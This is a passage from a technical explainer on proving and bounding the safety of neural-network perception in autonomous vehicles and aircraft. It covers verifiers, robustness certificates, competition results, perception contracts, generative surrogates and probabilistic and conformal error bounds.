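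To make such a brake less disruptive, they add a layer between it and the main system. In their example, the main system classifies an object in the road as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. Without the added layer, the emergency brake would later detect an obstruction and stop the car hard. The layer, which has its own, simpler learned model, could classify the object early on as possibly hazardous and have the car change lanes. Nobody has to prove that this layer is safe, because its job is to reduce how often the emergency brake has to act. They also consider several emergency systems for different conditions, with a selector to switch between them. The selector would probably need machine learning, although for a much easier task than driving.

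This division of labour is sensible because safety depends little on the parts that nobody can assure. Its strength is limited by what the simplest layer can detect. A radar that measures the distance to the car ahead supports the braking calculation well, but it helps much less with pedestrians in the dark. The US braking standard also covers them, so manufacturers need sensing that can pick out a person.

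### Objects that nobody anticipated

If a system could detect when it faced something new, it could compensate for gaps in its perception by slowing down or handing over control. Dietterich judges that computer vision has made major progress in detecting novelty, but that no method can guarantee to detect all of it.

To judge whether an image is unusual, software has to compare it with familiar images. Comparing them pixel by pixel is useless, so the software compares features that a network learned in training. But the network learns only the features it needs for its training task, and these may not distinguish a new kind of object from familiar ones.

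Dietterich illustrates this with an experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network learned six of the classes and then received images from all ten. In its 384-dimensional feature space, training had moved the six known classes away from the centre. Most images from the four new classes stayed near the centre, not at the edges where one might expect novel objects. Others overlapped with a known class, and these features could not distinguish them from it.

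His preferred remedy is to train the network on as much data as possible, with artificial snow, rain, rotations and noise, so that it forms features for nearly everything that varies in the known world. A person on a Onewheel, a self-balancing board with one large wheel, would still be new to the network. But it should at least have the features to represent that person as different from a cyclist or a pedestrian.

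## Proofs about a neural network on its own

Safe-distance rules and monitors start from a list of objects, and in most self-driving cars a neural network supplies that list. After training, a network is a fixed mathematical function, so people can try to prove things about it. Software called a verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a property that the network's output should have for every input in the set. It returns a proof or a counterexample, unless it runs out of time.

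### Bounds and splits

Verifiers work best on networks that alternate weighted sums with ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

Imagine a very small network that steers a car back towards the middle of its lane. The input *x* is the car's offset from the middle, between −1 and 1 metre. Two neurons compute

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*) and *h*₂ = max(0, −*x*)

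and the output *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ is the size of the steering correction. The task is to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, passes the whole range of inputs through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to settle the question, because the method treats the two neurons as independent, although they can never both be positive.

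The verifier therefore splits the range at *x* = 0. When *x* is between 0 and 1, *h*₂ is zero and *y* is at most 1. The other half gives the same result, so *y* never exceeds the limit of 1.5. If the limit had been 0.8, the verifier could have tried *x* = 0.9, found that *y* is 0.9, and returned that input as a counterexample.

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) showed that several verifiers of the time were versions of this procedure, known as branch and bound. The procedure searches for the smallest safety margin, where the margin in the example is 1.5 − *y*. The software keeps splitting the set of inputs, discards any part where the lower bound on the margin is positive, and stops if it finds an input with a negative margin.

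Better bounds reduce the number of splits. If the input *z* of a ReLU lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, its output never exceeds the line *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*). In the example, this gives *h*₁ ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 and *h*₂ ≤ (1 − *x*)/2. Adding these cancels *x* and proves, without any split, that *y* ≤ 1, which is the exact maximum. In large networks these bounds are also loose, so the leading verifiers combine them with splitting.

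### Why the exact problem is hard

Once a verifier has fixed every ReLU as either on or off, the network is linear and standard methods solve the remaining problem quickly. But *n* undecided ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for a network with 300 of them, so a verifier has to rule out nearly all of the combinations without examining them one by one.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a counterexample is easy to check, but finding one can be as hard as solving any other problem whose solutions are easy to check. One way to show the difficulty is to turn a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, with clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*".

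If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a neuron that computes max(0, *c* − *a* − *b*) outputs 1 when the clause "*a* or *b* or not *c*" is false and 0 otherwise. All clauses hold when the outputs of these neurons add up to zero. The network's inputs could also take values such as one half, so each variable needs a further test. The expression *x* − max(0, 2*x* − 1) works because, for inputs from 0 to 1, it is zero only at 0 and 1. A verifier that can tell whether all these quantities can be zero at once has solved the puzzle. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 100 test networks made from such puzzles.

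A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and computer scientists generally believe that no method can do that. This limit concerns the worst case, and many networks that people care about are much easier to verify.

### Five inputs with names

The oldest benchmark in the field is a set of 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs, which describe the distance between the aircraft and an intruder, their relative angles and their speeds. The network outputs one of five advisories: weak left, strong left, weak right, strong right or "clear of conflict".

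An engineer can write "if the intruder is far away, do not warn" as a range for each input and a condition on the output. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example from the engineers who designed the software: if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network must not advise "clear of conflict".

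Katz and colleagues built Reluplex, a verifier for such properties. It looks for a counterexample by assigning a value to every input and neuron, even if the values are inconsistent. It then corrects the weighted sums, followed by the ReLUs, which may make the sums wrong again. If it has corrected the same ReLU too often, it splits the problem into two cases.

The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the 116-second limit for each. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47, so verification also exposes faults that an engineer can try to fix.

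As with a monitor, the proof still holds if a sensor reports an intruder at twice its true distance, but the network's advice may then be wrong.

### The embedding gap

Even when a network's inputs are named, a property stated in metres and degrees does not apply to the network directly. Networks learn best from numbers on a common scale, so other software first converts the measurements into values without units. Network verifiers cannot reason about this conversion or about roads, and the tools that can reason about roads and vehicles cannot handle large networks. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) call this the embedding gap. Their Vehicle language lets an engineer state a property once, in real units, and translates it for both kinds of tool.

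They demonstrate it with a car in a crosswind on a straight road six metres wide. A sensor measures the car's sideways position with an error of at most 0.25 metres, and the wind speed changes by at most 1 unit per time step. A network receives the current reading *s*ₜ and the previous one *s*ₜ₋₁, and outputs a change *c* in the car's sideways velocity. Whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, the network must satisfy

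|*c* + 2*s*ₜ − *s*ₜ₋₁| < 1.25

This is enough to keep the car on the road. At the next step, the car is less than 3 metres from the centre, and 3 metres is half the width of the road. That limit allows 1.25 metres for the network, 1 for the wind and 0.75 for the sensor errors, with the error in the current reading counted twice. The same argument then applies to the step after.

Vehicle converts the limits of ±3.25 metres into 0.09375 and 0.90625 on the network's scale and passes the question to a verifier. Vehicle then returns the result to a proof assistant, where Daggitt and colleagues had proved the rest. If someone later retrains the network, the stored result no longer matches the network's file, and the proof correctly fails.

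The sensor's error limit is an assumption in this proof. Daggitt and colleagues also say that Vehicle isn't easy to apply to computer vision, which lacks clear criteria for correctness. Their example converts metres to network input with the formula (*x* + 4)/8. For a camera, the conversion would be the function *h* from the braking example, which turns a scene and its weather into pixels, and nobody can write that function down.

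### Robustness around one image

No known formula over pixels defines "pedestrian". Such a formula would have to be true for an image of a child in a yellow raincoat ten metres away and for one of a man in black at sixty metres, but false for an image of a poster of either.

Researchers usually prove local robustness instead. They take an image *x* that they already have and show that the network gives the same label to every image *x*′ with

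‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ *ε*

Here ‖*x* − *x*′‖ measures the difference between the two images, often as the largest change in any single colour value. If *ε* is 8/255, each colour value may change by up to eight levels on the usual 0 to 255 scale. This covers faint noise and slight changes in exposure, but not the change in the image when a pedestrian takes a step.

According to Cordeiro and colleagues, specifications usually cover only small regions around the training images because in most cases nobody can define mathematically which images a network will receive in operation.

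### Randomised smoothing

A branch-and-bound verifier has to examine the network's internal calculations, which becomes slow for large networks. Randomised smoothing only needs to run the network. It makes many copies of an image, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation *σ* to every colour value, runs the network on each copy, and outputs the most common label.

A small change to the original image shifts this cloud of noisy copies slightly. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share of copies with each label can't change much. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved how much change is safe. If the winning label has a probability of at least *p*, which must be above one half, the output stays the same within a radius of

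*R* = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. *R* is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of all squared changes.

With *σ* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, the radius is 0.58 if colour values run from 0 to 1. Within this radius, an attacker could change one colour value by more than half its range, or change all 150,528 values of a typical classifier's input equally, by less than half a brightness level each.

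The certificate applies to the combined vote, not to the network's answer to a single clean image. It is also statistical, because software has to estimate *p* from a sample. If 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, *p* is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 0.95. More noise gives a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise. In 2019 the method achieved 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

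### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a proof shows that no allowed change alters the label. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with recent methods that make networks easier to certify. He then gave the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images per network. Ladner and colleagues report the results, which are ordinary proofs and do not use smoothing:

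| Images | Allowed change per colour value | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

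Training for certification greatly reduces accuracy. Networks trained without regard to proofs label about 99% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, whereas at 8/255 the better network mislabels more than 40% of unaltered images. The wide network's score at 2/255 may understate its robustness, because the verifier timed out on one image in seven.

The competition's main track had 24 benchmarks, up from 16 in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 24 benchmarks contained 3,373 questions, on subjects ranging from aircraft and power grids to malware detection and image recognition. α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, answered 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

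The 94% is not a measure of how much of perception can be verified. Nearly a third of the questions concerned two text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, and α,β-CROWN answered all of those. The results for vision were mixed:

- The largest network, the image classifier VGG16, has 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, though some allowed only a single pixel to change.
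- For a simplified object detector working on images of 52 by 52 pixels, it proved 66 of 72 properties. Each required at least one box to keep predicting the same object.
- On 45 questions about traffic-sign recognition, no verifier proved robustness even once, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36.

One benchmark resembles the braking task. A generator network takes a distance and four numbers that describe the surroundings, and produces an image of a vehicle that far ahead. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the estimate must stay close to the original distance. The two leading verifiers each proved this in 8 of 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12. As with the decoder in *Generate and Verify*, a proof covers only the images that the generator can produce.

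Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong verdict or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, accounted for 955 of these cases, and its developer attributes invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58 and α,β-CROWN had one. There may be more false proofs, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and can reject a claimed proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On one benchmark, ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, while α,β-CROWN reported them for 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a false proof there could easily go unnoticed.

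### Proofs about the wrong arithmetic

Most verifiers analyze a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers. The computer in a car rounds its results, so the order of the calculations can change the answer. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 1. A computer working in single precision gets 0 if it adds first, because it cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1, but gets 1 if it subtracts first. Graphics processors may add numbers in varying orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines. Szász and colleagues tested several leading verifiers on networks designed to exploit such differences, and none of the verifiers reliably accounted for all the outputs the deployed network could produce.

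Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much this matters for networks that nobody has tampered with. The study's certifier uses a Lipschitz constant *L*, which limits how fast the gap between the two highest scores can shrink as the image changes. If the gap is 2 and *L* is 5, a change of 0.3 can reduce the gap by at most 1.5, so the label cannot change. The certifier's code had a formal proof of correctness, but only for exact arithmetic.

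Murray found false certificates for three normally trained networks, but only for changes of about two millionths or less. A search at the usual sizes, between 0.141 and 0.3, found none. Murray then altered the networks by adding large constants that cancel out in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors. This lowered their accuracy by less than two percentage points but made between 0.25% and 7.9% of their certificates demonstrably false. Rounding therefore seems a minor concern for a manufacturer that trains its own network, but a more serious one for a manufacturer that buys from a supplier it can't fully trust. Murray also presents a certifier that allows for rounding, with little downside on most of the networks tested.

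### Stable answers and true ones

A robustness proof is about small changes to a particular input, and better arithmetic and faster verifiers would not change that. One of the competition's benchmarks covers movements of an indoor camera, which are closer to what happens on a road than changes to separate pixels, but the movements are only around a hundredth of a millimetre. A car travelling at 20 metres a second with a camera that takes 30 frames a second moves 67 centimetres between frames. It would take more than 30,000 such proofs to cover that distance, and they would apply to only one scene in one light.

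A stable answer can also be wrong. Suppose a camera network misses a pedestrian in dark clothes at night and reports a clear road. The network probably gives the same answer for the neighbouring images, which are just as dark, so a verifier could certify that answer. A network that reported a clear road for every image would be perfectly robust. Certified accuracy excludes such errors by counting only certified answers that match labels people supplied in advance, but the images a car receives on the road have no such labels.

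## Proofs and statistical bounds for a camera, a network and a vehicle together

A car can stay in its lane even if its camera network is sometimes wrong. If the network misplaces the lane by half a metre in one frame and places it correctly in the next, a twentieth of a second later, the car has hardly moved sideways. A proof can account for this only if it covers the closed loop of camera, network and vehicle, rather than the network alone.

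### The two conditions of a perception contract

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, worked on such a proof for a small electric car driving along a straight, four-metre-wide lane in a simulator. A network called LaneNet picks out the pixels of the lane markings. Conventional software uses these pixels to calculate the car's offset *y* from the lane centre and the angle *ψ* between its heading and the lane. The steering angle is *ψ* + arctan(*Ky*/*v*), up to a limit, where *v* is the speed and *K* is a constant.

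For such a system, a perception contract *M* gives, for each true state *s*, a set *M*(*s*) of estimates that perception may return. Engineers choose a set *R* of safe states and a range *W* of weather and lighting. With *h* for the sensor, *g* for perception, *k* for the controller and *f* for the vehicle's motion, as in the braking example, the contract must meet two conditions:

- **Conformance:** for every *s* in *R* and every *w* in *W*, the actual estimate *g*(*h*(*s*, *w*)) lies in *M*(*s*).
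- **Correctness:** for every *s* in *R* and every estimate *ŝ* in *M*(*s*), the next state *f*(*s*, *k*(*ŝ*)) also lies in *R*.

The same kind of induction as in RSS shows that if both conditions hold and the car starts in *R*, it stays there. Satisfying both at once is difficult. A set that contains every possible estimate always conforms, but some of those estimates would make the controller steer the car off the road. Shrinking the set to only the true value makes it safe with any decent controller, but no real network is that accurate.

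Hsieh and colleagues divide the safe states into regions. In each region they compare the network's estimates with the true values and fit a linear relationship, which captures any systematic bias, such as a tendency to read too far left. The fit gives the centre of *M*(*s*). An optimiser then searches for the estimate nearest that centre that would make the controller steer the car out of *R*, and they set the radius just short of that estimate. CBMC, a tool that checks C programs, can then confirm the result on the actual code of the controller and the vehicle model.

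That proves correctness. Hsieh and colleagues test conformance rather than prove it, because nobody knows exactly how lighting, road surface and other conditions affect the image. They run the network on test images and count the estimates that fall inside *M*(*s*). Under some conditions more than 90% did, but the share was lower in parts of the state space.

One reason is that the proof requires the car's tracking error never to grow from one step to the next. Suppose the car is 5 centimetres left of the centre and the network places it 5 centimetres to the right. The controller steers further left, so the error grows and the estimate counts as unsafe, although the car is nearly two metres from the edge of the lane. A looser requirement would tolerate this, but someone would have to find one that still supports the induction.

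Hsieh and colleagues also warn against reading the share of conforming estimates as the probability that the car is safe. They sampled states and conditions uniformly, but some occur more often than others in real driving.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, put a statistical bound on conformance. If a share *p̂* of *n* random samples conforms, then with confidence 1 − *δ* the true share *p* satisfies

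*p* ≥ *p̂* − √(ln(1/*δ*) / 2*n*)

For 99% confidence and a gap of one percentage point, this takes about 23,000 samples, and a gap of one in ten thousand would take 230 million. The inequality assumes the contract was fixed before anyone drew the samples, but the paper's algorithm fits the contract to those same samples. A separate test set would be safer.

Li and colleagues applied the method to an aircraft that lands by camera from 2,300 metres out and to a drone that races through gates. Their algorithm starts with a wide range of conditions and narrows it until it finds a proof or a counterexample. For the aircraft, it found that a low sun could make the landing unsafe. This finding is useful even to someone who doubts the percentages, because engineers can test it as a boundary of the operational design domain.

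### Acting on the worst state that fits the image

A contract starts from the true state, which a car on the road doesn't know. It knows only its estimate. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, therefore turn the contract around. The preimage of an estimate *ŝ* is the set of all true states in which perception might have returned it:

*M*⁻¹(*ŝ*) = {*s* : *ŝ* ∈ *M*(*s*)}

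The controller then acts as if the car were in the most dangerous state in this set. If the camera reports a gap of 40 metres in fog, and the preimage of that reading runs from 28 to 45 metres, the car brakes as if the gap were 28 metres. Quanta Magazine illustrates the principle with a driver who drives 5 mph below the limit because the speedometer may be wrong by up to 5 mph.

Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car stays safe under two main assumptions. Perception must conform to the contract, and any action that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one. The second assumption is natural for the gap ahead, since braking that is hard enough for a 28-metre gap is also hard enough for a 45-metre one. It is less natural for steering, because a car near the left edge of its lane and one near the right edge are in equal danger but need opposite corrections.

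The method was tested in CARLA, a driving simulator, on an adaptive cruise control that follows another car and keeps its lane. One network detects the car ahead, LaneNet detects the lane, and the RSS formula triggers emergency braking. Three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers gave 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the real networks, it was safe only in the nine with clear skies, and in the other 45 it hit the car in front or left its lane.

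The correction made 33 of those 45 scenarios safe, or 73%. The car took 2.8% longer on average to finish them than with perfect perception, so it did not stay safe by crawling or stopping. In the other 12, according to the logs, the true state was at some point outside the preimage, so the theorem's first assumption was false and the theorem didn't apply.

The preimages came from data rather than a proof. The team simulated three hours of driving in 20 weather settings, collected about 5,000 pairs of true and estimated states, and trained a Bayesian neural network on them. The output of such a network varies slightly from run to run, and the team used the spread of outputs as the preimage. On test data, the preimage contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

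Nine of the 12 failures occurred with one steering controller, three with another and none with the simplest, although all three used the same networks in the same weather. The training data came from drives with a safe controller, so a controller that takes the car into less familiar positions may meet perception errors that the data didn't contain. If that is the explanation, a manufacturer would have to repeat the conformance tests after changing the controller, even if it didn't change the perception system.

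*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) had earlier applied a similar idea to a real quadcopter that had to land within a box 10 centimetres square. Its network converts each position estimate into an ellipsoid that should contain the true position of the landing pad. The ellipsoid missed the true position in less than 0.2% of test cases, and the quadcopter landed safely, while a version without the ellipsoids did not. Hand-designed perception can need such a contract too. The position estimates here came from a conventional algorithm that reads a printed marker, and most of their error arose because the camera and the motion-tracking system were not synchronised.

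Sun and colleagues also prove a bound on the failure rate. Because the ellipsoids were fitted to the data, the bound includes a term that grows with the number of parameters in the network. The bound assumes that all samples are independent and come from the same distribution as later flights.

### Replacing the camera with a generator

A contract treats the camera and network as a black box. A proof can instead include the real network and replace only the camera with a perception surrogate, a model that generates an image for each state, like the decoder in *Generate and Verify*. The surrogate, the perception network and the controller then form one larger network whose inputs are a few physical quantities, and a verifier can analyse it by bound propagation. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) explains that this makes it possible to use closed-loop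 methods developed for controllers that receive the state directly.

Sydney Katz and colleagues introduced the approach for aircraft in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021). An aircraft taxis at 5 metres a second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. Software shrinks images from a camera on the wing to 8 by 16 grey pixels. A small version of TaxiNet, a network for this task, estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading error, and a simple formula converts these into a steering angle.

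The team replaced the camera with a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained on images from a flight simulator. The GAN takes as input the aircraft's position, its heading error and two latents, which are numbers that account for differences between images taken in the same state. The team divided the starting states into 128 × 128 cells and used a verifier to work out where the aircraft could go from each cell.

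The bounds loosen over successive steps. A verifier that handles each step separately encloses all reachable states in a box, which also includes combinations of position and heading that never occur together, and the next step starts from the whole box. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), Feiyang Cai, Chuchu Fan and Stanley Bak reduced this problem by joining consecutive steps into a single network before calculating bounds. In one taxiing test with enlarged cells, a single-step method failed to prove safety three seconds into the run, while joining two steps succeeded. They also created a braking benchmark, but their verifier left much of it unverified.

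### Ten thousand starting points for an emergency stop

That benchmark is similar to the braking task from the first section. A car approaches a stationary obstacle from up to 60 metres away, at up to 30 metres a second. Twenty times a second, a network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image, and a second network converts this estimate and the car's true speed into a braking command. A grid divides the starting states into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres a second. The goal is to determine, for each cell, whether the car always stops in time.

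Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, combined several methods to answer it:

1. They simulate thousands of random starts in each cell. If any of them ends in a crash, the cell counts as falsified, even though some of its states may be safe.
2. For the remaining cells, they calculate bounds on distance and speed, one step after another. A cell is verified if the lowest possible distance stays above zero until the highest possible speed has fallen to zero.
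3. If the bounds are too loose, they tighten them, split the cell into smaller ones, or join several steps.
4. If that also fails, they work backwards from the crash to find all states that could lead to one, and try to show that the car cannot be in any of them.

The last step was the most useful, deciding 3,774 of the 6,536 cells the researchers verified on the grayscale benchmark. Joining several steps decided only three cells, and they don't yet know why.

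| Images | Surrogate | Verifier | Verified | Falsified | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grayscale | GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| grayscale | GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| colour | world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Many cells are falsified, but most of them provide little information about the network. The car in this benchmark can brake at no more than 7.93 m/s², so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 m/s. In just under a third of the grid, the car would hit the obstacle even with perfect perception and full braking from the start.

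In the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells. They estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total if the remaining cells are as hard as they were in grayscale. Nobody had previously reported results for the colour version at 20 frames a second.

This version uses a custom surrogate, a small world model with 28,591 parameters. Its only latent is the height of the sun, from the horizon to directly overhead, so it is clear which conditions the proof covers. A GAN's latents have no physical meaning, so a range of them doesn't correspond to any particular kind of weather. The proof allows the sun to jump to a new height in every frame, so it also covers sequences that could never happen.

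Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee of how closely the surrogate matches the camera it replaces. They compared images from two surrogates with simulator frames that the surrogates had not been trained on. On a scale where 1 means identical structure, the colour world model scored 0.82 and the grayscale GAN 0.45. The one benchmark they completed used the grayscale GAN, whose images were less faithful. Neither comparison measures the further gap between the simulator and a real road. The colour frames came from a single simulated town, and the surrogate has no input for rain, fog or a different obstacle. They also don't claim that their bounds allow for every rounding error.

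### The more accurate network is harder to verify

The colour results depend on a substitution. The original benchmark estimates distance with an attention network, which compares all parts of an image with one another. Attention is also the central operation in today's large language models. Verifiers have no efficient way to bound it, so Akinwande and colleagues used a convolutional network instead. They then gave each of three networks a budget of about 10 GPU-hours, starting with the same block of 100 cells, none of which the quicker methods had decided:

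| Perception network | Parameters | Cells verified | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 38 cm |
| attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 38 cm |
| attention, original size | 1.73 million | 10 | 17 cm |

The two small networks are equally accurate, so attention by itself roughly halves the number of cells. Network size has a much larger effect. The original network estimates distance more than twice as accurately as the convolutional one, but each proof takes about an hour, 12 times as long. A manufacturer that wanted the proof would be pushed towards the less accurate network.

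That may be acceptable for this task, since 38 centimetres is less than the width of a cell. It would matter more if the network also had to recognise pedestrians in the dark, because a network of 98,000 parameters would probably miss many that a larger one detects. Better bounds for attention would lessen this drawback, but vision-language-action models typically have billions of parameters, about a thousand times as many as the largest network in this test.

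### Controllers with no named outputs

In all of these systems, perception estimates a position or a distance, and a controller acts on it. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead verifies networks that map an image of 96 by 96 pixels directly to an action. One network brakes a car in the CARLA simulator, and the others perform three standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

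To construct the proof, the verifier starts with a range of states and calculates which images the surrogate can generate for them, which actions the network can take on those images, and which states can follow. The proof doesn't require knowing what the network represents internally, or whether it represents distance at all.

The proof still uses distance. The surrogate uses it to generate an image, and the equations of motion use it to calculate the next state. The requirement also refers to distance, because the car must stop no more than 3.5 metres behind the vehicle ahead and never hit it. Emergent perception can therefore be part of a verified system, as long as people describe the world around it in named quantities.

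Geng and colleagues also changed the surrogate's training objective, because its images affect the vehicle only through the network's actions. During training, they cover each patch of an image in turn and measure how much the action changes. They penalize the surrogate's errors most heavily in the pixels that most influence the action, and add a second penalty whenever its image leads to a different action from the real one. If the second penalty is too strong, the surrogate fits one particular controller and no longer resembles the camera.

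Their surrogate has no latents and generates one image per state, which made the bounds on how well a run meets its requirement 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. In the braking task, though, it was only slightly more faithful than the GAN. Runs with the surrogate departed from runs with the simulator's camera by 4.45% of the range of states, compared with 5.26% for the GAN. Akinwande and colleagues object that a model with one image per state leaves out the variation in light and weather that makes the problem hard. The bounds are narrower partly because they don't cover that variation.

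Both kinds of surrogate need a named state, which also limits how complex a scene they can handle. Distance and speed are enough to describe one stationary obstacle on an empty road, but every additional road user adds at least a position and a speed. Dividing each quantity into 100 steps gives 10,000 cells for two quantities and a trillion for six. At the grayscale proofs' average of a tenth of a GPU-hour per cell, a trillion cells would take 100 billion GPU-hours.

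Verifiers can avoid some of this work by splitting cells only where it helps. Geng and colleagues split each cell along the quantity that most affects the network's actions. On the pole-balancing task, which has four quantities, this reduced the share of starting states left undecided from 21.88% to 8.18% in the same 800 seconds. Such methods let verifiers handle a few more quantities, but describing a busy junction would take dozens.

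### Probabilities in place of worst cases

A worst-case proof needs a limit on perception errors, and occasional large errors make such a proof impossible. An engineer can instead estimate how often each error occurs and use those estimates to calculate the probability of an accident.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, analyse the full-size TaxiNet, a network that Boeing developed for an experimental taxiing system. They divide the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three. For each combination, they count how often the network gives each possible answer on a set of labelled images. They combine these frequencies with models of the controller and the aircraft's motion to form a Markov chain, in which the current state determines the probability of each next state. Software can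 then calculate the exact probability of an accident in this chain, however large the network is.

Earlier work had pooled all images into one set of frequencies. Watson and colleagues separated bright images from dark ones and found that TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline within 40 steps, assuming at least a 90% chance that it starts in the central band and points straight ahead. This was 3.0% in bright light and 55.1% in the dark, compared with 30.7% for pooled images. Pooling therefore greatly overstates the risk in bright light and greatly understates it in the dark.

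They also prove a rule for longer journeys. Suppose that the probability of an accident in any one stretch is at most *ε*, and that each stretch leaves the aircraft in a condition in which the same limit applies to the next. Then the probability of an accident within *k* stretches is at most

1 − (1 − *ε*)ᵏ

For stretches of 20 steps in bright light, they could prove this with *ε* = 0.01. The bound is 9.6% after ten stretches and 63% after a hundred. For any mixture of bright and dark stretches, *ε* is 0.306, and the bound reaches 84% after five. These are upper limits, so the true probabilities may be much lower. Even so, a small risk per stretch accumulates quickly unless it is exactly zero, as it was for a simulated race car on straight sections of track.

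Watson and colleagues advise treating their probabilities with caution because the model is coarse. It also draws the perception error at each step independently of earlier errors. In reality, a shadow that confuses the network in one frame will probably still be there in the next, and several errors in a row in the same direction are much more dangerous than the same number scattered over a minute.

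The error frequencies are estimated from limited data and may not hold in other environments. To account for the limited data, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, replace each frequency with a confidence interval and calculate the probability of success for the worst values within the intervals. This gives a nested guarantee that, with 95% confidence for example, the system succeeds with at least a certain probability. For a new environment, they collect fresh data and estimate the probability that the error frequencies there lie within the original intervals.

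In a simulated task where an agent had to reach a target, the guaranteed probability of success was only 58%, although the agent succeeded in every test run. The check for new environments worked well on large changes. It gave values between 0.65 and 0.78 when nothing had changed, and zero in all ten environments with a strong sensor bias. Peper and colleagues left out smaller biases, which they could not clearly label as inside or outside the model.

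They calculate such a value for each state and report the median, because states with little data would otherwise dominate the result. This is a weakness in a safety argument, because the median does not depend on how bad the worst half of the states are, and one bad state can cause a crash.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a simpler way to put an error band around a network's output. It works with any network and doesn't require knowing how the errors are distributed.

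Suppose a team has 999 images for which it knows the true distance to the obstacle, none of which it used in training. It runs the network on all of them, sorts the errors by size, and takes the 990th smallest. If that is 1.8 metres, the team reports every later estimate as *d̂* ± 1.8 metres. This band contains the true distance with a probability of at least 99%. In general, for *n* images and a permitted miss rate *α*, the team takes the error with rank (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, and calls it *q*. The coverage statement is then

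P(|*d* − *d̂*| ≤ *q*) ≥ 1 − *α*

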